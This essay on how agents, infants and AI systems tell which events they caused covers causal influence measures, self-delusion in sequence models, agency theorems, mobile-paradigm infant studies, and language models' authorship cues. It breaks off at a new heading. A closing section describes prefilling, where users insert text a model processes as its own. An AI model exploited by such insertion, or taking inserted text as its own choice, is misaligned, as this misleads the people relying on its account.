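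Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, describe transfer entropy as a non-linear extension of Granger causality that measures causal influence only under certain conditions. One condition is that the record includes anything that affects both series, which fails here because the log omits the timer's signals. If the log included them, they would be enough to predict the flashes, and the commands would add nothing to the prediction.

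The measures can also miss a real influence. If the robot pressed a working switch exactly once every two seconds, past flashes would already predict the next one, and the transfer entropy would be zero.

Pressing at random moments solves both problems. The table shows the results expected over 1,000 intervals. In the last two rows, the robot ignores the timer's signals and presses at random in a tenth of the intervals, while the timer keeps flashing the lamp.

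| | Flashes after a press | Flashes without a press | Contingency | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer triggers presses, switch disconnected | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| Random presses, switch disconnected | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Random presses, switch working | 100 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.9 | 0.28 bits |

The working switch has a lower transfer entropy than the disconnected one had under the timer, because the timer now produces flashes that the robot's commands do not predict. High transfer entropy is therefore not evidence that an influence is real.

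The choice of commands also matters on real robots. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes experiments with Puppy, a four-legged robot with a motor at each hip. Hoffmann and Pfeifer calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of motor and sensor channels. Under random commands, the strongest information flows ran from each motor to the angle of its own hip, with weaker ones to the knees and the pressure sensors in the feet. When Puppy ran with a fixed gait, the flows were larger and linked different channels, and this pattern varied with the gait.

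Hoffmann and Pfeifer attribute the larger flows to the structure that the gait imposes on the robot's movements. But a gait also coordinates the legs, so a command to one leg may predict what happens at another without causing it. The random commands give better evidence of which motor affects which sensor.

### Observing an action and performing it

Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes two probabilities that are conflated in the robot's log. P(flash | press) is the probability of a flash given that a press has occurred. P(flash | do(press)) is the probability of a flash if something makes the robot press, regardless of the timer's state. With the disconnected switch, the first is 1 and the second is 0.1.

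The difference comes from the causal structure. The timer determines both the press and the flash, so the probability of any combination of the three is:

P(timer, press, flash) = P(timer) × P(press | timer) × P(flash | timer)

Intervening on the press removes the middle factor, so the press no longer carries information about the timer. The probability of a flash then falls to the timer's own rate of 0.1. Statisticians call a common cause such as the timer a confounder.

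The robot can intervene itself, but only if its choice to act is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose it decides to press the switch whenever the room gets dark, and a light sensor on the wall also turns on the lamp then. The robot's own software made the decision, but darkness is still a confounder because it causes both the press and the light. A random-number generator normally makes the choice independent, but it wouldn't if the robot and the timer took their random numbers from the same circuit.

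The robot only needs to act randomly some of the time. It could replace one command in twenty with a random choice between pressing and waiting, and use only those trials to estimate the effect. The estimate will be imprecise at first, but more random trials will improve it, whereas more data from the timer's schedule would not.

### Measures of control

Seitzer and colleagues turned the robot's own variation in action into a measure of control. They start from the observation that an agent's influence depends on its situation. For example, an arm can move a block only when it is close enough to touch it. Their measure, causal action influence, is the conditional mutual information between the action and the next state of an object:

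influence in state s = H(next state of object | s) − H(next state of object | s, action)

Suppose the robot's arm is above a working switch and the robot presses it half the time. Before the robot knows its action, it has one bit of uncertainty about whether the lamp will be on. Afterwards it has none, so its influence is 1 bit. If the lamp came on in 80% of cases with a press and 20% without, the influence would be 0.28 bits. If the arm were out of reach and the lamp flickered at random, the uncertainty would be one bit both before and after, so the influence would be zero. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains once the action is known distinguishes an object the robot controls from one that is merely unpredictable.

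To estimate this, Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an object's next position from the current state and the action. They then gave it 64 random actions for the same state and measured how much each prediction differed from their average. In a simulation in which an arm picks up an object, this measure identified states in which the arm could influence the object with an average precision of 0.96 out of 1. A score based only on the object's unpredictability reached 0.73, and the simulator's record of contacts reached 0.77.

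The measure also helped the robot learn. When Seitzer and colleagues rewarded the simulated robot only for influencing the object, the robot learned to grasp, lift and hold it within 2,000 episodes. When they added the measure to the usual reward as a bonus, the robot reached a 60% success rate four times faster.

This kind of influence differs from having caused a particular event. In an example from Seitzer and colleagues, an arm that is close to an object but moves away from it still counts as having influence, because another action would have moved the object. If the robot held its arm above the switch without pressing, and a technician turned on the lamp from the wall, the robot's influence over the lamp would be just as high as if it had pressed. The measure shows where the robot could have an effect, but the robot would need at least its log of commands to work out whether it had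 one.

The calculation also looks only one step ahead. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), which uses the same measure, points out that this keeps prediction errors from building up. But if each step lasted 100 milliseconds, a press would show no influence on a lamp that lights 250 milliseconds later. Seitzer and colleagues leave influence over several steps to future work.

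Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is closely related. It is the maximum mutual information between a robot's actions and a future state, over all possible ways of choosing the actions. A robot that can light any one of four lamps at will has an empowerment of two bits over them. Seitzer and colleagues explain that their measure is a lower limit on one-step empowerment, but is easier to compute and refers to a particular object. Empowerment is even further than their measure from registering an event as one's own, because it measures what the robot could do and has the same value if the robot does nothing.

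Researchers have applied a similar idea to video games under the name "contingency awareness", a term from Watson's work on infants. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012) had a program learn which parts of the screen in Atari games depend on the player's latest action. Choi and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to work out the action from successive images, so that it would attend to the character the program controls. Seitzer and colleagues write that exploring games in this way led to record scores.

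Inferring an action from an image requires care, however, because the image can contain clues that the action did not cause. If a program always moves left when an enemy appears on the right, the enemy's position helps to identify the action, but the action did not put the enemy there.

All these quantities measure causal influence only if the actions vary independently of hidden causes, or if the state includes every common cause. The robot must also have tried each action in each kind of situation. Seitzer and colleagues assume that the robot observes the full state, which rules out a hidden timer.

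Sampling random actions inside a learned model does not remove the need for this assumption. As with the robot that always pressed its switch at dawn, a network trained on presses that followed the timer's schedule would learn to predict the light from the press. If simulated presses and pauses were sampled equally often, the estimated influence would be one bit, the maximum, even though the switch does nothing. The randomness has to be in the actions that produced the data. Adding the timer's signal to the state would not be enough if the robot always followed it, because the data would contain no example of the timer signaling while the robot waits.

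### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Confounding causes a different error in systems that learn by watching someone else. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a record from the items before it. If the record consists of an expert's actions and their results, the model can imitate the expert by carrying out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can draw false conclusions from its own behaviour.

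In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model's training data include which box the expert opens and what is in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The model correctly learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize.

Now the model has to choose. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks each box with a probability of 0.5. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it calculates:

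P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there and if it were not. Neither applies to the model, which was equally likely to open box 1 in both cases. Treating the choice as an intervention removes them:

P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Without the correction, the model would predict a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, and would be wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The location of the prize has the same role as the timer, because it determined both the expert's action and the result.

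A frog in the box would reveal this mistake at once, but the mistake can persist when results are less clear. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses among five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows what a model should conclude after pulling lever 3 once, if it started out thinking each lever had a 0.2 probability of being the best.

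| Result of pulling lever 3 | Probability that lever 3 is best, treating the pull as the expert's | The same, treating the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No payout | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Without the correction, the model becomes more confident in lever 3 even after a failure, because it treats the pull as evidence that an expert favoured this lever, and that evidence outweighs one missing payout.

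Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. In two of the three uncorrected runs, the model settled on a wrong lever, and in one of these it pulled that lever 19 times. With the correction, the model tried more levers early, and it chose the best lever in 14 of its last 15 pulls across the three runs. These six runs illustrate the problem, but they are too few and too short to estimate how often it occurs.

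The correction depends on knowing the causal structure. If someone put the prize into whichever box the model had picked, the choice would determine where the prize was, and a probability of 1 would be right. The correction is also unnecessary if the model can see everything the expert knew, and makes little difference if the observations reveal most of it.

A model can learn the correction if it chooses its own actions during training while an expert tells it what the right action would have been. Ortega and colleagues call this "counterfactual teaching", and it requires an expert who is available to answer. They regarded learning the correction from recordings alone as an open problem, because a recording does not show what would have followed a different choice.

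They also compare the correction to the efference copy. In both cases the system has to register which items in its input came from itself. The comparison gives a sense of agency a second use, in reasoning as well as in motor control. A system that can't tell its own choices from an expert's will learn the wrong lesson from them. (Language models face the same problem, because their own text enters the same record as the user's.)

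### Learning to represent an intervention

A designer could program the do-operator into a system, but the system might also learn to distinguish intervening from observing. Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues in *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness* that an ordinary variable can represent an intervention. He holds that, under suitable conditions, a system that learns to pursue goals will come to represent its own interventions, and that these representations can serve as a representation of itself.

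To see how such a variable would work with the two boxes, suppose the record contains 100 boxes the expert chose and 100 the model chose at random.

| Who chose | Boxes opened | Prizes found | Probability of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Model | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Record without this variable | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |

If the model includes a variable for who chose, ordinary conditional probabilities give the right answer for both the expert's choices and the model's own. Without that variable, the model would predict a prize 75% of the time, which is wrong for both.

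But the variable helps only if the model's choices were independent of hidden causes. The timer-controlled robot could label every press "mine", since its own controller sent the command, and still conclude that the disconnected switch worked. To avoid this error, it would need separate labels for presses that the timer triggered and presses it made at random.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) describes Bennett as arguing that successful adaptation favours separating intervention from observation, and notes that this argument requires additional assumptions about a system's representations and incentives. The boxes example can't establish Bennett's broader claim about consciousness, because one could answer the question about prizes just as well using a table with one extra column. Nayebi also mentions recent philosophical work by Herrmann and colleagues (2026) that tries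 to reduce reasoning about interventions to ordinary probability by adding variables.

### What capable agents must have learned

Bennett describes how a system might come to represent its interventions. Several mathematical results instead concern what a system must have learned if it performs well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

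*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition. An agent that reliably gets good results despite all kinds of disturbances must take into account how the immediate causes of those results work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on back through the environment.

The proof shows how an observer could recover such a model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on. The observer tells the agent that everything is working as usual with probability q, and that otherwise someone has switched the lamp on. The agent should guess "off" as long as q × P(off) is more than 0.5, where P(off) is the usual probability that the lamp is off. If the agent changes its guess when q falls to 5/7, P(off) must be 0.5 ÷ (5/7), or 0.7.

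The observer then repeats the procedure after telling the agent that someone has changed a dial's setting. If the probability of "off" now comes out at 0.1, the agent's guesses contain the information that the dial affects the lamp. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through an example with the same numbers.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed and makes the best decision after every change, including changes to things it cannot observe. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the observer can still recover an approximate model, though it may lack weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions in which a variable happens to have no effect on the average result.

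This is a demanding condition, and current systems may not meet it. *CausalDreamer* (2026) compares two learned world models on a scale where random actions score 0. On tasks that the researchers had modified, for example by changing the background or an object, the models averaged 0.31 and 0.25. On four tasks in environments absent from training, neither model planned meaningfully better than chance. The theorem gives a requirement for robustness, so it implies nothing about what an agent that isn't robust contains.

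Richens and Everitt also consider only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, and this assumption matters more for the sense of agency. The agent guesses whether the lamp is on, but its guess has no effect on the lamp. The causal model that the observer recovers therefore includes the dial and the lamp, but not the agent as a cause of either. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to agents that act on their environment, since the assumption mainly made the proof simpler.

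Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for such agents, for example a robot that handles tools in a factory. But the algorithm in their shorter paper starts with a list of the variables that the agent's decision affects directly, and does not recover how these variables work. If a robot's decision moves a switch that controls a lamp, the algorithm can recover from the robot's behaviour how the lamp depends on the switch. The link between the decision and the switch, which is the link a sense of agency is about, has to be supplied, and the algorithm does not recover how reliable it is.

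### Is the agent in its own model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer to that link. They consider agents that pursue goals over many steps, and show that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable one contains an approximation of:

P(next state | current state, action)

Their method again works by offering choices. Suppose the robot has to press a switch ten times, and can choose beforehand whether to aim for the lamp to light at most r times or more than r times. If each press works with a probability of 0.8, the better choice changes from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 8. An observer who sees the robot change its choice there can infer that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84.

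For an agent that is not perfect, Richens and colleagues give a limit on the error:

error ≤ √(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. This bound doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. A robot that only has to light the lamp with its next action must pick the best action, but it doesn't need to estimate how often that action works.

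The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that may choose partly at random and need to do well only on average. He also states the assumption that makes the result causal, that choosing an action amounts to do(action). If this holds only approximately, the error grows by the size of the mismatch. The robot and its timer violate the assumption badly, since the probability estimated from their log would be 1, while the true effect of pressing is 0.1.

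Under this assumption, a capable agent must have information about what its actions do. It needs this information to model its own causal role, but the information is not enough to determine which events the agent caused. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of P(next state | current state, do(action)) does not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

To see why, suppose something flips a hidden coin before each of the robot's turns. In one room, the lamp comes on if the coin lands heads, whatever the robot does. In another, the lamp comes on if the coin lands heads and the robot waits, or if the coin lands tails and the robot presses.

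| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Probability of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room, robot presses | On | Off | 0.5 |
| First room, robot waits | On | Off | 0.5 |
| Second room, robot presses | Off | On | 0.5 |
| Second room, robot waits | On | Off | 0.5 |

However long the robot presses at random, it will find the same probabilities in both rooms. Its contingency and its causal action influence are zero in each. Yet in the second room every press changes whether the light comes on. To find this out, the robot would have to see the coin or know how the lamp works. The problem disappears if the observed state and the action fully determine the outcome.

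These theorems also do not require the agent to represent the action as its own. Richens and colleagues say that they show a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A policy could contain accurate probabilities for the effect of a press but nothing that distinguishes the robot's press from a technician's.

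Whether an agent needs that distinction depends on its tasks. Nayebi proves that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite and confident predictions, an agent that keeps no record of the difference must do badly on at least one of them. Suppose there are ten boxes instead of two. If the expert chose the box, it is certain to contain the prize, but if the agent chose it at random, the probability is only 0.1. To bet well on the contents in both situations, an agent would have to remember who chose. If it only ever saw boxes that it had chosen itself, it would not need to remember this, and only tests of its behaviour in new situations could show whether it had learned the distinction anyway.

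## Which behaviour shows that a system models its own causal role?

Infants cannot report which events they think they caused, so psychologists infer this from their behaviour. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have often used the mobile paradigm. A baby lies in a crib under a mobile, and a ribbon connects one leg to the mobile, so kicking moves it. Babies of two months and older soon move more than they do without the ribbon. By five or six months, they also move the tied limb more than the others.

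Babies kick more when their kicks move a mobile, and many researchers have taken this as a sign of an early sense of agency, assuming that the baby has noticed what its kicks do. But if the moving mobile is rewarding, a baby might kick more because reward has followed kicking, without representing the kick as a cause. The same doubt applies to a robot that presses a switch more often once the switch lights a lamp.

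### A babybot without a causal model

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues tested the simpler explanation in 2018 with a simulated "babybot". *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Each of the babybot's four limbs could be in a top, middle or bottom position, and could move up, move down or hold still. The babybot repeated movements that had produced an effect, but it did not predict effects or represent any link between them and its actions. Even so, it came to move the connected limb more than the others, and it learned over a time course fairly similar to that of infants.

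More kicking is therefore not enough to show that a baby has a causal model, though the baby may have one. Georgie and colleagues describe a similar case, an experiment in which newborns turned towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when it came from outside as when they touched themselves. The newborns distinguished self from world, but they could do this with a reflex that weakens whenever there is touch on both the hand and the cheek.

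One behaviour did seem to require more than the babybot had. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) cites a 1978 report by Rovee-Collier and colleagues that infants kicked even more after the mobile was disconnected, as if trying to bring the effect back. Psychologists call such a temporary increase an extinction burst. The babybot did not produce one. A simple reward learner would not, because the value it gives kicking only falls once the rewards stop, so nothing makes it kick more. For example, if kicking has a value of 0.8 and each kick moves that value a tenth of the way towards the reward received, the value falls to 0.72 after one unrewarded kick and to 0.65 after the next.

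### What a burst of kicking shows

*From Movement to Action*, an EEG study of infants aged 3 to 4.5 months, looked for both the burst and a neural sign of violated expectation. The infants' movements animated a picture until the connection stopped working. Some infants then showed a mismatch negativity, a change in the brain's electrical activity that follows an unexpected event. As a group, these infants also had a stronger burst in the connected limb than the others. The study interprets the combination as evidence of a causal model and concludes that the sense of agency is only beginning to emerge at this age.

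The result is good evidence that some of these infants expected the picture to move, but weaker evidence that they represented their own movement as the cause. The robot that always pressed its switch at dawn would also register a large prediction error on the first morning that stayed dark, even though its presses had never caused the sunrise.

Spisak and colleagues built a model that predicts effects, to see whether it would behave more like an infant. At each step, a neural network chooses how active each limb will be and predicts how the mobile will respond. The model also keeps an interest score for each of ten activity levels in each of the four limbs. If the prediction error exceeds 0.1, the model treats the result as a surprise and sets that level's score to its maximum of 1. If the prediction is about right, the score drops by 0.1. The network then learns to favour the movements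 with the highest scores.

In 20 simulated runs, the model came to move the connected limb more than the others, but it took over a minute of simulated time, while infants seem to do so within the first minute. When the researchers cut the connection, the average over the runs showed a burst in the version of the experiment where the mobile's response was proportional to the limb's activity, but not in the version where the mobile responded fully whenever the activity passed a threshold. Individual runs varied, and many showed no clear burst. Spisak and colleagues point out that studies of infants have been just as inconsistent.

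A burst of movement can arise in this model because the missing response is a surprise, which makes the connected limb's movements interesting again. Interest fades as the network learns to predict no response. The model has to predict the response for this to happen, but it never compares what happens when it moves with what would have happened if it had kept still.

When Spisak and colleagues stopped their model from learning from prediction errors, it could no longer identify which limb was connected, and they suggest that prediction may be necessary in infants too. But the babybot found the connected limb without predicting anything, so their model needs prediction only because of how the rest of it is designed. The model also needed a moderate amount of random variation in its movements. With almost none, the limbs moved so similarly that it could not find the connected one, and with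 too much it had little control over any of them.

Another simulation shows how directly a designer can produce a burst. In *From Kicking to Causality*, Xu and Triesch (2025) placed a simulated infant under a mobile and gave it different rewards, including the distance the mobile travelled and a causal influence score. The score measures how far the distribution of what the infant sees after an action differs from the distribution of what it sees overall. With a quiet mobile, both rewards taught the infant to move the connected limb. The researchers then shook the mobile with a random force throughout the experiment. The distance reward was high whatever the infant did, so the infant learned nothing useful from it. With the influence score, the infant still learned to move the connected limb.

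When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise to the influence score, disconnecting the mobile produced a burst of movement. Adding the same reward to the distance reward produced no clear burst. With a quiet mobile, the loss of the main reward outweighed the surprise, and with a shaken one, noise hid the surprise. Xu and Triesch see this as evidence that a burst depends on an accurate model of one's effects. But the burst also depended on the reward for surprise. A system with an equally accurate model but no such reward could sensibly stop kicking when the mobile was disconnected.

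Xu and Triesch call the random force a confounder, but in causal inference it was only noise. It was independent of the infant's actions, so it could mask the effect of a kick but not create the appearance of one. A hidden timer that triggered both the kicks and the shaking would have been a confounder, and the influence score would then have been high even with the ribbon cut.

### Movement and stillness

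Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, studied real infants and measured the movements of the baby and the mobile together. They tracked 16 infants aged three to four months with motion-capture cameras. At first the mobile was still, and then the experimenter moved it regardless of what the baby was doing. Next, the researchers used ribbons to connect one of the baby's feet to a sensor, and a motor turned the mobile faster for larger movements. Finally, they detached the ribbons.

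| Period | Average movement of the trigger foot |
|---|---|
| Experimenter moves the mobile | 6.07 metres per minute |
| First minute with the ribbons | 6.42 metres per minute |
| Each infant's most active minute with the ribbons | 10.12 metres per minute |
| After the ribbons come off | 10.30 metres per minute |

Foot movement fell by 34% when the experimenter set the mobile moving, so a moving mobile does not by itself make babies kick. Sloan and colleagues argue that this also counts against the idea that the mobile rewards kicking. That doesn't quite follow, since a baby who enjoys the moving mobile might stop kicking to watch it.

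They consider the continued kicking after disconnection strong evidence that the babies expected the mobile to respond. But the last two averages hardly differ, so there was no burst here. A reward learner that unlearns slowly would also keep kicking for a minute or two, and the period after disconnection lasted only 96 seconds on average. Spisak and colleagues note that babies also tend to become fussier as an experiment goes on, which could keep them moving too. A comparison group that spent the same time in the crib without ever controlling the mobile would help separate these explanations.

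The timing of the kicks is more informative than their number. With the ribbons attached, the infants typically moved for about 3.2 seconds and then paused for about 2.3. Sloan and colleagues point out that a baby who never stopped moving could not rule out another cause of the mobile's motion. *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, an article for general readers that Kelso co-wrote, describes the pattern as a kind of test in which the babies see what happens when they kick and when they don't.

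Pausing can help a baby work out whether its kicks move a mobile. Suppose the baby considers two explanations equally likely. In the first, its kicks move the mobile, which moves 90% of the time when the baby kicks and 10% of the time when it doesn't. In the second, a draught moves the mobile 90% of the time, whether or not the baby kicks.

| | Chance that the mobile moves if kicks cause it | Chance that it moves if the draught does | Expected information |
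|---|---|---|---|
| Baby kicks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Baby keeps still | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |

Another kick would teach the baby nothing, because the mobile would be expected to move whether the kicks or something else caused it. If the baby pauses and the mobile stops, the probability that its kicks are the cause rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A reward learner has no reason to pause to find this out, since pausing brings no reward. A system that pauses when pausing would settle the question, and stops doing so once it knows the answer, behaves as if it is considering both explanations.

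Xu and Triesch's score can similarly fall as the simulated infant kicks more often, even when the infant controls the mobile completely. Suppose the mobile always moves after a kick and never otherwise, and the infant records 1 for movement and 0 for stillness. If it kicks half the time, the value after a kick is 0.5 above the overall average. If it kicks 90% of the time, the difference is 0.1. If it kicks constantly, the difference is zero, and so is the score.

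Spisak and colleagues describe earlier work by Butko, Movellan and Watson on a controller that chooses actions to reduce its uncertainty about whether something is responding to it. The controller accounted for how infants behaved with a simple robot that reacted to their voices. But its creators doubted that a brain could carry out the full calculation, and thought a simpler approximation was more realistic.

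It is less clear that the infants in the ribbon experiment paused to find something out. Sloan and colleagues examined one infant in detail and found that he also froze whenever the experimenter moved the mobile. When his own kicks began to move it, he froze again and started moving only once it had stopped. The pauses gave him useful evidence whether or not he was looking for any. After about a minute and a half he moved almost continuously, perhaps because he had found out what he wanted to know, or perhaps just because he had got used to the mobile.

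Sloan and colleagues look for the moment of discovery in the largest increase in each infant's movement rate. One infant's rate nearly doubled within a minute, while another's rose gradually over six. The traditional criterion, movement at 150% of the baseline rate, would have put both in the same category. *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* mentions a child who doubled her activity but showed no sign of having discovered anything. A sudden increase does not prove discovery either, because an infant who kicks more also gets more reward for kicking, which could speed up learning without any insight.

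### Five tests

Here, a correlation tracker is a system that counts how often an outcome follows each of its actions within a fixed time and repeats the most successful action. A system that models its own causal role represents its actions as causes and can predict what would happen if it acted otherwise. The table shows what each should do when an experimenter changes the task. Spisak and colleagues list changes to the delay, the limb connected to the mobile and the mobile's reliability as future tests of their model.

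| Test | Correlation tracker | Model of its own causal role |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of earlier feedback, regardless of what the system does | Repeats actions that happened to come just before the outcome, until their success rates even out | Varies its actions or pauses, then stops trying to produce the outcome |
| Outcome becomes equally likely without the action | Keeps acting, because the outcome still follows | Stops acting, because acting makes no difference |
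| Longer delay between action and outcome | Loses the effect if the outcome falls outside its time window | Learns the new delay and applies it to other actions that work through the same mechanism |
| Another agent copies its movements | Counts the copy as its own if the timing fits, and otherwise ignores it | Expects the copy to stop when the other agent can't see it |
| A different object comes under its control in mid-task | Keeps trying to steer the old object until failures outweigh past successes | Makes a few test movements, then uses what it already knows about the controls |

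The replay test is the standard control in research on infants. Experimenters record when the mobile moved for one baby and play the same movements to another, who has no control over them. Infants who control the mobile move more. The model by Spisak and colleagues does too, though the difference is smaller, and in one version the replay group was unexpectedly more active for the first two minutes. The mobile's movement alone therefore can't explain the kicking, but a system that only tracks correlations could still pass the test, because in the long run a replay favours no action over any other.

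A harder test makes the outcome equally likely without the action. The tracker would fail it because it looks only at what happens after it acts. A system that also counted what happens when it does nothing would pass, since it would find a contingency of zero, but it could do this with four running totals and no representation of cause.

The delay test can also mislead in the other direction, because a system with a good causal model will be surprised too when a lamp that used to respond at once takes a second. But it should have less to relearn than a tracker that keeps a separate record for each switch. Suppose three switches work through one circuit and an engineer adds a delay to it. After a few presses of the first switch, a system that represents the circuit should expect the same delay from the other two, while the tracker would have to learn the delay three times.

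A system can be right to count itself as a cause of another agent's movements when that agent is copying it. The second arm in Stoytchev's experiment was a pasted recording, but a person who imitates a robot moves because the robot moved. The robot should therefore register that it influences the person's arm, but only through the person. If the person turns away, only the robot's own arm will still follow its commands. A robot that predicts this before it has seen the person turn away has represented more than the delay between its commands and the movements it sees.

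How quickly a system adapts to a new object depends largely on how long its memory is. Suppose a tracker has recorded 90 successes in 100 attempts when the experimenter switches the object. If it weights all attempts equally, its estimated success rate stays at 50% or above for the next 80 failures. If each new attempt instead makes up one tenth of the estimate, the rate falls below 50% after six failures. The second tracker looks far more flexible, but it has no more of a causal model than the first.

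A better sign is how the system treats actions it has not yet tried on the new object. Suppose a video game player has been steering a red square with four keys, and control switches to a blue one. The player presses "left" and the blue square moves left. If the player represents the keys as controlling whichever square is currently theirs, they will expect "up" to work without testing it. A tracker that keeps a separate record for each combination of key and square will not expect this. It could still learn to by training on thousands of games in which control switches, so the test is most informative when the system has not encountered that kind of change before.

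Failing a behavioural test is also ambiguous, because the system may be unable to remember enough of what just happened. *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants* (Spisak, Benad and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of an experiment in which two-month-olds, but not newborns, changed how they sucked on a pacifier when the pitch of its sounds depended on how hard they pressed. The researchers varied seven factors, including prediction, strength and sensory noise, in two types of learning system. Results from both types suggested that memory, meaning the number of past sounds the system could use, was a key factor in the difference between the age groups.

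### Finding oneself in a video game

In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, De Freitas and colleagues (2023) tested the search for the controlled object directly. They created several simple video games that showed a set of candidates on the screen, and players had to work out which one they controlled in order to do well. The 124 human participants were nearly optimal, but well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms that had learned much more complex video games were far from optimal.

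Suppose a screen shows four identical squares. One obeys the arrow keys, and the other three are decoys that each move at random in one of four directions. After one key press, an average of 0.75 decoys will have matched the key by chance. The average number that have matched every press falls to 0.19 after two presses and 0.05 after three. A player who keeps track can therefore be fairly sure which square they control within two or three moves.

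An algorithm that chooses its move from the current image alone can't find its own square, because nothing in the image marks it. It has to compare successive images with its own recent key presses. Even if it can, ordinary reward learning doesn't directly reward this. The algorithm receives points for reaching a goal, and has to learn over many games that using a few moves to find its square will help it score later. People seem to start by working out which square they are. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this ability to orient themselves lets people cope flexibly with new settings.

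The result concerns algorithms that learn a game by trial and error, and does not show that the people used a causal model in the strict sense. When the decoys move independently of the player, matching key presses with movements is enough to identify the player's square, much as it was enough for Nico to match its own actions with movements in the mirror. The games would be a stronger test if a decoy copied the player's square with a slight delay, or if a square moved on its own just as the player tended to press a key.

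ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI systems from the ARC Prize Foundation, also consists of games without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A total score on such games doesn't show how well a system finds out what it controls, because it combines this with everything else the games require. If nothing else goes wrong, a system that identifies its object in every game but works out the goal in only 60% of them finishes as many games as one that identifies its object in 60% and then always works out the goal. In a game where only one thing on the screen ever moves, finding it takes a single key press, and the score depends entirely on the other skills the game requires.

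An experimenter could test how much having to identify the object it controls impairs a system's performance by running each game in two versions, one that leaves the object unmarked among several candidates and one that marks it with a bright outline, and comparing the scores or the number of moves needed. The experimenter could then switch the controlled object halfway through, moving the outline with it in the marked version. This would show whether the system detects the change in its role or only identifies its object once, at the start.

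## Can language models tell what they caused?

A language model acts by producing text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, separate software picks one, and the model takes that token and everything before it as input for the next step. The chosen token plays the role of the robot's motor command, and the same token, returned as input, plays the role of reafference.

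The input also contains text from elsewhere, such as the user's messages and attached documents. If the model can use tools, for example to edit files or send emails, the tools' replies go into the same input. These replies are usually the model's only information about what its commands did outside the conversation.

Stoytchev's robot and Nico had a record of their commands separate from the camera image. A language model has no such record, so it processes a token the same way whether it generated the token or someone else typed it. Users and developers can exploit this by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, which is called prefilling. If they insert the word the model would have produced, its internal activity will be the same as if it had generated the word itself, so nothing in that activity could reveal who wrote it.

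The model still has some cues to authorship. Markers in the text show which turns belong to it, although a prefill also sits inside those markers. The style or content may be out of character, or a word may have had a very low probability under the model. The model also stores some of its internal activity from earlier tokens, which may include preparation for a particular answer. This stored activity is the closest thing it has to an efference copy, but the model computes it before the software picks a token, so it records what the model was likely to write rather than what it wrote.

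Suppose one answer in 100 is an insertion, drawn at random from a list of 50 words. When asked for a word that a sentence about a clock brings to mind, the model might give "time" a probability of 0.3 and "bread" 0.0001.

| Word in the answer | Probability if the model produced it | Probability if someone inserted it | Probability that it is an insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time" | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
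| "Bread" | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The model would have good reason to disown "bread" but none to disown "time", even on the rare occasion when someone had inserted "time".

### A word the model did not choose

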